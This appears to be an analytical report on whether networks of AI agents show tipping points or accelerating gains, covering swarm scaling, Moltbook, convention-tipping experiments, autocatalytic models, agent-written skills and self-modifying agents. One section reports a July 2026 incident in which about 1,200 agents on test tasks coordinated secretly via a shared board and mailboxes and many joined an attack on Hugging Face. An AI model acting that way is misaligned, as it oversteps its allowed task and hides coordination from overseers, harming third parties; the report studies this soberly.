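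Very large projects are the natural place to look for such cases. Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools, had a swarm build a web browser from scratch. Lin describes the browser in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* as a successful proof of concept that fell far short of polished software. To find out whether the project needed a swarm, someone would have to give a single agent the same budget and much more time.

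### The Navier–Stokes run

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the largest reported success of a swarm. The problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow, as described by the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion, always stays smooth. It is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous list of hard questions in mathematics. According to *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, by the futurist Ramez Naam (2026), the run used about 10,000 agents working concurrently over 88 hours.

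It is unclear whether mathematicians outside OpenAI have verified the proof. The introduction to Naam's post links to a VentureBeat report that OpenAI cannot rule out having benefited from a researcher's private data in its coding tool, Codex. If it did, the model and the swarm don't deserve all the credit for the proof.

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to about 100 years of work by one agent. If Ord's range applies to this run, the swarm made as much progress as one agent would make in one to six years. Nobody would run a single agent on one problem for that long, so even if the swarm only saved time, it may have made the result possible in practice. But the range comes from a different model, and extending it to 10,000 agents is a guess.

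Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, credits the result mostly to a very powerful model, not to the swarm. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast, according to Understanding AI. His remark is more believable because he has more reason than most to promote multi-agent work, though OpenAI also benefits if people are impressed by its model.

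Splitting the credit between the model and the swarm by percentage can be misleading, because the proof may have required both. This would be the case if a weaker model would have failed even with 10,000 agents, and a single agent using the new model would have failed in 88 hours. Brown's figure makes more sense as a judgement about which was harder to replace. A slower run with fewer agents might have reached the same proof, but a larger swarm of weaker agents probably would not have.

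Brown also said he had no evidence that the run needed 10,000 agents, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. At λ = 0.6, a swarm of 1,000 would have taken about 350 hours, or two weeks, to do the same work. OpenAI had not tried a smaller swarm, because running thousands of agents is expensive.

Results from October give Brown's view some support. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #189* that OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, and to many others, using an average of three hours of "Pro-level" compute on each question. A Pro setting may run several attempts in parallel, and these problems may be easier than Navier–Stokes. Still, a strong model evidently solved many open problems with far less than a century of agent time on each.

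### Naam's case for diminishing returns

Naam argues that adding agents mostly makes AI faster and does much less to help it solve harder problems. He distinguishes several ways in which the gains can shrink. If output grows as a power of the number of agents, doubling output takes four times as many agents at an exponent of 0.5, 32 times as many at 0.2 and 1,024 times as many at 0.1. If the gains are logarithmic, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same number of points to a score. If the gains are weaker than logarithmic, each tenfold increase adds fewer points than the last.

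Naam concludes that in the clearest evidence from larger teams, gains grow logarithmically with team size or more slowly. He therefore doubts that even a billion copies of today's models could keep producing breakthroughs on the hardest problems. Forecasters of an intelligence explosion often assume far better returns. In one 2026 model that Naam criticises, doubling the research workforce makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, a λ of about 1.4.

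The Opus 5.5 results fit his argument, since the larger groups ended up little better than a group of ten that had enough time. But a score that rises logarithmically does not contradict Ord's estimate. Suppose a single agent gains 10 points on a test each time it uses ten times as many tokens. At λ = 0.6, ten agents are worth four times as many tokens as one agent, which adds 6 points. A hundred agents add 12 points and a thousand add 18. The score is logarithmic in the number of agents even though their speed follows a power law. Much of the flattening comes from the test, since a single agent's score also flattens as it uses more tokens.

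For the same reason, a flat score curve is weak evidence about research, where useful output isn't capped at 100%. Naam's case is strongest if large groups stop improving on tasks with room to improve, while a single agent given more time keeps improving. That would show the agents are failing to combine their work. If all groups end at the same score, they may have reached the limit of what the model can do or what the test can measure.

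Naam's extrapolation is the least certain part of the argument. One of his charts extends the experimental curves to a billion agents, but the Opus 5.5 comparison used at most 100. He acknowledges that he has less experimental data than he would like and that the returns may change. Training could well change them. According to Brown, earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. If developers keep improving at training models to cooperate, curves measured on today's models will underestimate how much later models gain from more agents. Clark expects that better coordination could increase the returns, but he doesn't measure by how much.

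None of these studies shows a number of agents beyond which the gains accelerate. In the Opus 5.5 tests, most of the gain came from the first ten agents, and on ProgramBench extra code writers stopped helping after four. Planners kept helping as their teams grew, but the improvement was steady and did not accelerate. The comparisons end at 100 agents, so they cannot exclude a threshold at 1,000 or 10,000, and the Navier–Stokes run gives only one data point at that scale. To look for a threshold, a developer would have to run swarms of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents on the same problems until each swarm stopped making progress, and record the time taken and the problems solved.

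## Does behaviour spread through networks of AI agents in cascades?

In the swarm experiments, developers decided how many agents to run and what each should do. The third proposition, that changes in one module spread to others, is easier to study where agents choose which others to answer and copy. Two cases in 2026 were large enough to look for cascades in: Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, and an incident in July in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents began working together without permission. Researchers have also run controlled experiments on how many agents it takes to change a group's habits. In any of these cases, behaviour could spread without a gain in capability, and both the spread and a gain in capability could happen without a critical point.

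### A forum where few agents reply

Moltbook works like Reddit. Agents write posts, vote and comment on others' posts, and reply to comments. Although 1.6 million agents have registered, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted only about 185,000 that posted or commented between late January and early October. They also cite the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the registered agents, an average of 88 each.

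The number of active agents peaked at about 124,000 a week during the launch and then fell more than tenfold. By October, only a few dozen new agents a day were joining in. Because people register the agents, even the early surge probably reflects human curiosity more than agents attracting other agents.

Moltbook satisfied the first proposition almost at once. Williams and Ferdinand, whose work *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) summarises, found that nearly all active agents were connected within a day. But the agents replied to one another far less often than people do on Reddit and Bluesky. Lu and colleagues report in *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* that 93.5% of posts received no reply. None of these studies reports a gain in what the agents could do together.

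Some behaviour spread anyway. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month and found more conflict in threads that began with hostile posts. Agents also picked up the customs of particular communities and objected when others broke them. Quarrels rarely escalated, because the agents tended to stop replying. Some of the conflict may not come from copying, since a provocative topic can make every reply hostile even if the agents ignore one another's tone.

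Replies offer a more direct test for a chain reaction, because each comment answers exactly one post or comment. By October, Moltbook had 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments, so each item had received 0.82 replies on average. This average is not evidence of a multiplication factor below 1, because comments can never outnumber posts and comments combined, so the average is below 1 for any finished set of discussions.

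The shape of the discussions is more informative. In a branching process with k at exactly 1, a discussion four times as large is typically twice as deep and twice as wide. De Marzo and colleagues found that a Moltbook discussion four times as large is only about 15% deeper but 4.6 times as wide. Popular posts attract many direct replies, but those replies start few further exchanges.

### The claim that hubs keep Moltbook subcritical

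Lu and colleagues attribute the lack of collective behaviour to the shape of the network. They start from the model of group influence by Iacopini and colleagues, in which a habit can spread suddenly if groups influence their members strongly enough. They argue that in most Moltbook discussions, a few very active agents, or hubs, broadcast to an audience whose members hardly interact, so the participants don't function as a group.

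To measure this, the researchers score how evenly a discussion's members take part across the platform. The score is 1 if all the members belong to the same number of discussions, and it falls towards 0 as one member belongs to far more than the others. Moltbook averages 0.41, compared with 0.69 for a conference whose 403 attendees wore proximity sensors.

Lu and colleagues combine this score with three other features of the network into a factor, Φ, that multiplies the strength of group influence. They estimate Φ at 0.65 for Moltbook and 1.25 for the conference. If group influence had a strength λ_Δ of 1.5 before this adjustment, it would be about 0.98 on Moltbook and 1.9 at the conference afterwards. In the original model a jump requires a value above 1, so a habit could spread suddenly at the conference but not on Moltbook. Lu and colleagues call Moltbook subcritical in this sense.

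They also ran 1,040 simulations of 100 agents each to show that such jumps occur. The agents followed fixed rules and did not use language models. Some runs paired the agents at random each round, and others put them in groups of three or five. In groups of three, when 5% of the agents began with a norm, about 2% had it at the end. When 15% began with it, 97% had it at the end. When 10% began with it, the norm either almost died out or spread to nearly everyone in every run.

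This jump occurs because an agent in a group of three adopts the norm only if both companions already have it. Two random companions both have the norm about one time in 400 when 5% of agents have adopted it, and about one time in 44 when 15% have. Tripling the starting share therefore makes adoption nine times as likely, and every new adopter raises the chance further.

The simulations are a valid example of a discontinuous transition, but they give little support to the claim about hubs because none of the runs included a hub-dominated network. The pairs and groups also followed different rules. In a pair, a single adopter had a 5% chance of persuading its partner each time they met. The comparison therefore changed both who met whom and how much persuasion an agent needed.

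In the simulations, a norm that started with 5% of the agents reached about 91% of them when they interacted in pairs, but almost disappeared when they interacted in groups of three. If Moltbook's groups are collections of separate one-to-one contacts, these results suggest that a norm could spread there more easily than in true groups. The spread would be gradual, so the absence of a sudden jump would not rule out collective behaviour.

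The estimate of Φ is also fragile. Lu and colleagues tested 500 combinations of three uncertain settings. Φ for the conference was always more than 1.5 times Φ for Moltbook, but only 31% of the combinations allowed a jump at the conference but not on Moltbook. They also say Moltbook would need over 30% of agents to start with a norm, and compare this with the 6.5% of posts that get a reply. Those percentages measure different things, because an unanswered post can still change how its readers behave.

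Using a conference as the comparison also widens the gap between people and agents. Reddit threads, which work much like Moltbook's, score 0.52 for even participation, and using them instead shrinks the gap from 0.28 to 0.11.

Hubs also affect Φ in two ways. They lower the score for even participation, but they raise another factor, which increases as some agents become much better connected than others. When Lu and colleagues break down the difference between the networks, this second factor makes a negative contribution, which they interpret as hubs suppressing the spread. But in their formula, Moltbook's stronger hubs raise its Φ through this factor, and the conference has the higher Φ despite its weaker hubs.

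The researchers also tested 22 language models in groups of 8 to 24 agents. The norm was to state a confidence level and number one's points in technical discussions. Under identical conditions, adoption ranged from almost no agents with one model to almost all with another, so the norm's spread depended heavily on the model. Every model had the same score for even participation, but only because the researchers had decided who would take part in each thread.

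None of this measured problem-solving, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that a society unable to spread a simple convention could not do the harder work of reasoning together. But agents can divide a task without all adopting the same habit. In the financial-report example, the agent that extracts figures and the one that writes code need to agree on little more than a file format.

### How many agents does it take to change a convention?

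Experiments on conventions offer cleaner evidence of thresholds. Most use the naming game, in which two agents at a time each choose a word and score a point if the words match. The agents remember only their last few rounds and get no reward for agreement across the whole group.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with groups of 24 agents and ten possible names. With three of the four models they tested, the whole group settled on one name within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents agreed about as quickly.

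These groups became more capable in a narrow sense. Two agents choosing at random from ten names match one time in ten, but after the group has settled they match almost every time. The change was fast, but it happened as the agents gained experience, while the number of agents and links stayed the same. This does not show that adding agents or links suddenly gives a group a new ability.

To look for a tipping point, Ashery and colleagues waited until a group had settled on a name and then added agents that always used a different one. With enough of these committed agents, the other agents switched. The share required ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the names. In a similar experiment with people, it was 25%.

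In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found a similar range within a single model. In groups of agents running a version of DeepSeek-R1, a committed minority of 3% could switch the group from one word to another, but switching it back took more than 63%. Some conventions changed without any committed agents, and others persisted however many there were.

Flint and colleagues also found that the critical share settles at a fixed value once the population is large enough. At a threshold of 3%, for example, it takes 30 committed agents to tip a population of 1,000 and 3,000 to tip one of 100,000. Adding ordinary agents therefore does not bring a large population closer to the threshold. The threshold is a real critical point, but it is a share of agents committed to one choice, so a network can grow without ever reaching it.

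The position of the committed agents also matters. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of up to 100,000 agents. To avoid running a language model for every choice, they used tables of how four models respond to each possible memory. In networks of 10,000 agents with strong hubs, the median critical share of committed agents was about 3% when they were the best-connected agents, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest links.

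These results weaken the case that hubs prevent collective change. A hub that sticks to the old convention can hold back the agents around it, but one that promotes a new convention reaches far more agents than an ordinary member does. The results do not directly refute Lu and colleagues, whose argument concerns influence that only a group can exert, because agents in the naming game influence each other in pairs. Still, a network dominated by hubs could change suddenly.

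More links do not have a consistent effect either. In the table, the committed agents occupy random positions and promote the convention that the population would normally reject.

| Model | Critical share with four links per agent | Critical share when any two agents can meet |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 17% |
| QwQ-32B | 42% | 44% |
| Phi-4 | 13% | 29% |

When any two agents can meet, a population of Phi-4 agents is more than twice as hard to tip as when only some pairs can, but a population of Llama agents is easier to tip. Agreement usually took longer with fewer links, up to twelve times as long. But with one pair of words, large populations of Llama agents never agreed when any two could meet, and always agreed when each agent had only four fixed neighbours. This agreement disappeared when Passaro and colleagues kept reshuffling the neighbours, so the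 agents evidently needed repeated contact with the same few partners.

### Does agreement depend on the size of the group?

Other researchers have looked for a critical number of agents. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) uses a standard physics model of magnets to describe how agents follow a majority. Suppose each agent holds one of two opinions, and let m be the share holding the first minus the share holding the second. If the agents have no preference of their own, an agent that sees a lead of m chooses the first opinion with probability

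½(1 + tanh(βm)),

where β is the strength of the majority's pull. The lead is stable when m = tanh(βm). If β is 1 or less, the only solution is m = 0, so any majority fades. At β = 1.1, a lead of about 0.5 can last, which means that three-quarters of the agents hold one opinion. The transition is continuous, and it depends on β. The number of agents matters only if it changes β.

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, 2024) found that behaviour does spread through networks of AI agents in cascades. The majority's influence weakened as groups grew, and beyond a critical number of agents, groups lost their ability to agree and coordination became practically impossible. This critical size grew exponentially with the models' language ability. According to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), recent models could coordinate in groups larger than the 150 to 250 people typical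 of informal human groups.

The 2026 study, by contrast, tested three newer models in groups of 20 to 500 and found that the majority's pull stayed about the same or grew slightly as the groups got larger. The difference in results may come from the models or from the opinions they discussed. If the pull keeps growing with group size, adding members could be enough to bring a divided group to agreement. But the increase was small, and the study presents it mainly as a danger, because a large group could hold on to a bad opinion as firmly as a good one.

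Experiments with ten agents may also be a poor guide to how a thousand will behave, because some effects appear only at certain group sizes. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that a group's bias towards one convention can change in strength and form as the group grows. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that adding more AI agents to mixed groups of people and agents does not steadily strengthen or weaken agreement.

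*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls social simulation with language models an "emerging but still unreliable methodology". That criticism applies most when researchers use models as stand-ins for people, and less here, because the question is how AI agents themselves behave. A greater limitation is that choosing between two equally good words is much simpler than deciding whether to adopt a new way of working.

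### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity test tasks, intending each agent to work alone. Some of them found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared board, and many eventually took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

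Three hours after the first message on the evening of 8 July, 53 agents had posted on the board. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 had taken part and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 agents that were active on the board while it was under way.

Behaviour clearly spread between these agents. For example, they began using mailboxes, which let them leave messages for a particular recipient. An agent created the first mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent seems to have had the same idea independently. Others then began to copy it, and by 13 July the agents had sent more than 19,000 messages through mailboxes. Because at least two agents seem to have invented mailboxes separately, counting users alone would overstate how much of the spread came from copying.

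It is much less clear that the number of agents grew by a chain reaction. In the second three hours, 23 more agents posted on the board, fewer than half as many as in the first three. If each arrival had attracted more than one other at a steady pace, the second period would have brought more newcomers than the first. The large increases came on 10 and 11 July, when OpenAI was launching new batches of agents. Some of those agents would have found the board on their own.

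The attack looks more like a tipping point, because the share of active agents taking part rose quickly from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed that an early step had worked. But that news also gave every reader of the board a new reason to join, so the agents who joined need not have influenced one another. Finding a critical point would require repeating the episode with different numbers of initial participants and seeing whether the outcome changed abruptly.

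The agents were also unusually alike. About 95% were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had the same aim and were stuck on similar problems. A message that persuades one such agent will probably persuade most of the others, much as firms with similar savings all adopt a new system at the same price. In a network of different models working for different companies, the same message might persuade very few agents.

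The end of the incident doesn't reveal a critical point either. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process probably shut them down. Activity dropped sharply, so nobody knows whether the collaboration would have kept growing or faded by itself.

### Did the group become more capable?

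The incident offers more evidence about capability than Moltbook or the naming games do. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The group often succeeded because some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own task to gain information for the others.

This kind of gain doesn't require many agents. Suppose an experiment ends the run of whichever agent performs it. A single agent can't use the result, but if there are two, one can perform the experiment and the other can use the result. A hundred agents can try many more experiments, but the qualitative change comes with the second agent.

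The judgement that no single agent could have done this is also less certain than an experimental result, because nobody tested it by giving one agent the same total budget and enough time. The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. They warn that these agents made errors and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was. The group also failed at many of its larger goals, and its agents sometimes got in one another's way. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others only about 40 seconds to object.

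Much of the work ran through hubs. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and other agents passed parts of their assignments on. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to that one agent. This kind of network therefore supported a good deal of collective behaviour here, although Lu and colleagues regard it as an obstacle. An important difference is that these agents answered one another's requests, whereas most posts on Moltbook got no answer.

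Training may explain part of that difference, as Brown's account of earlier reasoning models suggests. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in some cases, but the investigators did not examine how much this contributed.

Such training could change the multiplication factor without adding agents or links. Suppose 20 agents read each request on a board, and 4% of them act on it and post a new request. Each request then leads to 0.8 others on average, so the activity dies out. If training raises the share that act from 4% to 6%, each request leads to 1.2 others, and the activity can keep growing. A developer could make this change with one model update.

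## Could AI modules produce new modules at an accelerating rate?

An agent at the bookkeeping firm might write a script that reads dates from invoices, then use that script inside a second one that flags late payments. If each new module makes the next ones easier to build, the stock of modules could grow faster and faster. This is the most exact form of the fourth proposition, that gains produce further gains, because researchers have worked out mathematically how such a stock grows. Their theory, which comes from work on the origin of life and the history of technology, predicts explosive growth only under assumptions that AI modules may not meet.

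### Networks that make their own parts

A catalyst is a molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up. In 1986, Stuart Kauffman argued that sets of molecules that catalyse one another's formation are almost certain to appear once there are enough kinds of molecule (*Autocatalytic Sets and Biological Specificity*, 2013). No molecule in such a set has to copy itself. Hordijk and Steel define these autocatalytic sets by two conditions (*Autocatalytic Networks at the Basis of Life's Origin and Organization*, 2018). Every reaction needs a catalyst that comes either from the set or from a supply of simple "food" molecules, and the reactions must be able to build all their ingredients from that food.

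In Kauffman's model, molecules are strings made of two kinds of unit, and a reaction joins two strings or cuts one. As the strings get longer, the number of possible reactions grows faster than the number of molecules. With strings of up to 10 units, there are about 2,000 kinds of molecule and 16,000 reactions. If each molecule has a 1 in 100,000 chance of catalysing any given reaction, it catalyses 0.16 reactions on average. With strings of up to 13 units, there are about 16,000 kinds of molecule and 180,000 reactions, so the average rises to 1.8. Hordijk, Steel and Kauffman (2019) simulated the model in *Molecular Diversity Required for the Formation of Autocatalytic Sets* and found that autocatalytic sets become very likely at that maximum length.

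The threshold usually lies between one and two catalysed reactions per molecule and rises only slowly as the strings get longer. According to *Autocatalytic sets in polymer networks with variable catalysis distributions* (2016), Kauffman's original argument required catalysis to grow exponentially with string length, but linear growth is enough.

The size of the first autocatalytic sets to appear depends on how molecules form. With strings of up to 10 units, *Minimal autocatalytic networks* (2012) reports no sets below an average of 1.20 catalysed reactions per molecule. Just above that level, the few sets that appeared were large, containing 1,222 of the 16,388 reactions on average. Hordijk and colleagues also studied a model in which every molecule forms directly from food, and the typical set in that model had only about four kinds of molecule. AI skills look more like this second case,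 because a language model can often write a new skill from a description without assembling it from older ones.

AI modules can also meet the definition trivially. The definition allows outside catalysts, so if one general model can write every module a firm uses, those modules already form an autocatalytic set, with the model as part of the food. No module helps to make another, and the number of modules grows only as fast as the model writes them. A network can therefore sustain itself without growing faster as it gets larger.

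### The adjacent possible

Kauffman calls the things that are one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, turn this idea into an equation. In its simplest form, every combination of i existing items has a chance of αⁱ of producing a new item at each step. Combinations of many items therefore succeed less often, but there are far more of them. Adding up all the combinations of a stock of M items gives

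new items per step = (1 + α)^M − 1.

With α = 0.01, a stock of 100 items grows by 1.7 items per step, and a stock of 500 grows by about 144. The table shows the path of a stock that starts with 10 items.

| Step | Items in stock | Items added in the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 115 | 2.1 |
| 225 | 205 | 6.7 |
| 240 | 540 | about 220 |

The stock takes 65 steps to grow from 10 items to 20. It passes 2,000 at step 242 and 10 billion one step later. When combinations succeed at random, Steel and colleagues calculate that the explosion comes after 242 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 12. Their simulations allowed at most four items to be combined at once and the stock still exploded after about 250 steps, so the explosion doesn't depend on combining hundreds of items at once.

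In this version, any starting stock eventually explodes, so there is no critical point. A critical point appears when items can also disappear, as a module does when a website it reads changes its layout. Steel and colleagues ran 10 simulations in which each item had about a 1% chance of disappearing at each step. Seven runs exploded and three died out. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, show that gains and losses can balance, but that the balance is unstable. For α = 0.01 and a loss of 2% per step, they balance at about 127 items. A smaller stock shrinks towards nothing, while a larger one grows until it explodes.

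That is a critical number of modules, as in the original suggestion. But it depends on α and the rate of loss, which nobody has measured for AI modules. Cutting the loss from 2% to 1% would let a stock of 10 modules grow on average.

### Trying each combination once

The equation retries every combination at every step, even those that have already failed or succeeded. Cortês and colleagues note that it therefore counts the same inventions repeatedly. When they correct for this in the case where every combination works, growth slows only slightly. They have no simple correction for the more realistic case where few combinations work, and the difference can be much larger in that case.

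Suppose each combination gets only one try. At α = 0.01, the 1,023 combinations of ten items produce 0.1 new items in total on average, so the stock will probably stay at 10 forever. An item that joins a stock of M allows new combinations, which yield 0.01 × 1.01^M further items on average. This average is the multiplication factor k for inventions, which is 0.03 at 100 items and passes 1 at about 463.

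A collection of 300 items that nobody has tried to combine then grows to about 324 and stops, while a collection of 400 grows explosively. Real modules probably fall between the two versions, because a combination that failed last year may work with a better model. But then some of the growth comes from the better model rather than from the number of modules.

### Who tests the combinations?

Someone or something also has to find the combinations that work. At α = 0.01, a combination of five modules has a 1 in 10 billion chance of working. A stock of 500 modules has about 255 billion such combinations, so the equation adds about 26 new five-part modules per step, which assumes that all 255 billion are tested.

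Suppose a firm can test 10,000 combinations of modules per step and one in 10,000 works. It gains one module per step whether it has 500 modules or 5,000, so growth is linear. If a good model discards most of the hopeless combinations before testing, one test in 100 might succeed. Growth is then 100 times as fast, but still linear.

The result changes if modules do the testing. If each module performs 20 tests per step, doubling the stock from 500 to 1,000 modules doubles the number of tests per step from 10,000 to 20,000. The stock then grows exponentially, by 0.2% per step, and doubles about every 350 steps. An explosion like the one in the table also requires the number of tests per module to rise as the stock grows. Cortês and colleagues mention a limit on testing as a possible extension but leave it for later work.

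In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman describes new ideas as combinations of old ones and concludes that growth is ultimately limited more by how many ideas people can turn into something usable than by how many they can generate. Automated research has the same problem. *AIM* (2026) describes a system that has to choose which research ideas to explore first, because implementing and checking every plausible idea would take too many resources. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), two participants named validation as the bottleneck in finding good ideas, since AI can already generate many ideas.

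Even unlimited testing would not guarantee accelerating progress, because the equation counts inventions but doesn't measure their quality. Jones, in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, calls the process "a combinatorial march down an exponential tail". Suppose the values of combinations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so higher values are rarer. The best of K combinations is then worth about ln(K) + 0.58 on average. With 500 modules, the best of the 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations is worth about 347. One more module doubles the number of combinations but raises the best value by only 0.69. If a few combinations were worth vastly more than the rest, each added module could bring a larger gain.

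### Skills that agents write themselves

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million published AI skills in spring 2026, compared with 37,000 in a January count. This growth resembles the steep part of the curve, but it is weak evidence that skills were producing skills, because the count doesn't separate skills written by people from those written by agents. The count also includes a skill twice if two of its sources list it, and a broader search may explain part of the increase.

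To test whether skills help, Li and colleagues gave agents the benchmark's 87 tasks, with and without human-written skills, using 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Human-written skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. With three of those combinations, agents also wrote their own skills before attempting each task. With these skills, their success rates were 8 to 12 percentage points lower than with no skills.

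Some agents never found the skills they had written, some spent effort writing skills when they needed it for the task, and some followed confidently worded but wrong instructions. The measured gain from human-written skills may be too high, because the researchers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. That selection doesn't explain why agents performed worse with the skills they wrote themselves.

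*SoK* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the benchmark showed a smaller loss of 1.3 points. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) found no reliable gain from model-written skills for data cleaning, extraction, analysis and reporting. Irrelevant text in the same format worked about as well as the skills.

These agents wrote their skills without first learning from attempts at the work. Results improve when something checks the skills. Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2026), in *SkillAxe*, had models diagnose and revise their skills, which closed 47–67% of the gap to human-written ones on SkillsBench. On a set of spreadsheet tasks, a library of 22 skills learned from earlier attempts raised the success rate from 16% to 52%. That is a large gain from few modules, about 1.6 percentage points per skill, but it would support acceleration only if the later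 skills had added more than the earlier ones.

In *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents turned repeated steps into tools and repaired them using cases with known answers. In production, the tools cut the typical response time by 42%, and on 1,500 past alarms they reduced errors by up to 53%. The tools mostly made existing work faster and more reliable, and the checking depended on answers that the agents had not produced. Rewriting skills without any feedback can make them worse. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) followed expert-written skills through 30 rounds of unchecked revision and links their declining performance to the loss of specific original content.

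### What happens as the library grows

A new module can contribute to later ones only if agents keep and reuse it, and many don't. *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026) notes that several earlier systems typically made temporary tools, although Voyager, an agent that acts in a simulated world, accumulates the code it writes. In *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 made 21 tools during one set of office tasks and used 12 of them in later tasks. Tasks that used the new tools showed no detectable gain in score over ordinary command-line work.

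Agents can also reuse modules often while the number of modules barely grows. *LAGO* (2026) describes a 150-task run in which agents reused stored procedures 276 times and created 51 new ones. The library started with 123 procedures, fell to about 80 after the system removed duplicates, and ended with 86. Agents built on similar models may be especially likely to duplicate one another's work. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026), repeated attempts to design a code library converged on the same designs.

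Adding skills also makes it harder to choose the right one. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) summarises a test on artificial libraries in which agents chose correctly 92% of the time with 64 skills, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. If all skills are equally useful and a wrong choice achieves nothing, the three libraries are worth about 59, 100 and 164 skills that agents always choose correctly. On average, each of the first 64 skills adds the equivalent of 0.92 such skills, each of the next 64 adds 0.64 and each of the last 128 adds 0.5. The larger library is still better, but the gain per added skill falls, whereas the equation requires it to rise.

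Where this happens depends on how agents search. *Skill-Use* (2026) found that agents missed the right skill more often when the library grew from one skill to ten, but that results changed little between ten and 30. *SkillOps* (2026) compared search methods on libraries of 200 to 2,000 skills. As the library grew, the success rate fell from 42.7% to 35.9% with one method but rose from 42.7% to 49% with another that follows links between skills. Nearly all of that gain came by the time the library had 1,000 skills.

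Human-written skills show a similar pattern. On SkillsBench, scores rose 18 points on tasks that came with one skill, 19 on those with two or three, and only 10 on those with four or more. Each group contained different tasks, so the last group may have been harder to help with.

Revising skills and adding new ones can also increase the processing each task requires. *SkillZip* (2026) found that skills grew to about five times their original length after five rounds of self-revision, and an agent has to process that extra text every time it uses them. In *Graph-of-Skills* (2026), expanding a library from 500 skills to 2,000 tripled the tokens used per task when agents received the whole library. A search that supplied only relevant skills kept token use nearly flat. Better search can therefore avoid much of the extra processing for a large library, but it doesn't make each new skill more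 valuable than the last.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that lets coding agents modify their own code, whereas writing a skill usually leaves an agent unchanged. In each round, the system picks agents from an archive and has them produce altered versions of themselves. It tests the new versions on coding problems, adds some to the archive and discards the rest. An agent that becomes better at coding might also become better at improving its own code, which would make the process self-feeding.

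The archive doesn't grow as the adjacent-possible equation describes, because each new agent is an altered copy of one parent, not a combination of several. Testing also limits its growth. If the system can test 100 new agents a week, the archive can grow by at most 100 a week, however many agents it already contains. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) adds that the agents use frozen models, whose parameters stay the same. Changing an agent can therefore improve how it uses the model, but cannot make the model itself more capable.

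*Hyperagents* (2026) points out that people also wrote the part of the earlier system that tells agents what to change, and the agents could not edit it. Gains therefore build on one another only if getting better at coding also makes agents better at modifying themselves. The newer system lets agents edit that part too, which removes one limit, but they still have to test their changes.

To tell whether such a system is accelerating, researchers could measure how much improvement each test brings while the model and the testing budget stay the same. The size of the archive would not show this. If one altered agent in 50 outperforms its parent in early rounds and one in 20 does later, with gains of similar size, the process is speeding up. If the rate instead falls to one in 200, progress slows to a quarter of its earlier pace, even though the archive may keep growing.

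## Could AI research done by AI sustain its own acceleration?

An agent that rewrites its own code can only make better use of its underlying model, but companies that train models can use AI to build better ones. Their AI systems write code, run experiments and help design the next model, which then does the same work better. Most forecasts of an intelligence explosion rest on this feedback loop, and economists have worked out the condition under which it would speed up by itself. Whether real AI research meets that condition has to be measured, and the measurements so far are poor.

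### The condition for acceleration

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a company can do with a given set of chips, and let L be the amount of research labour. In a standard economic model of research,

growth rate of A = A^(−β) × L^λ.

λ is the parallelisation exponent from the swarm experiments, and β describes how much harder it gets to find improvements as the easy ones run out. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate a fixed team of researchers can achieve.

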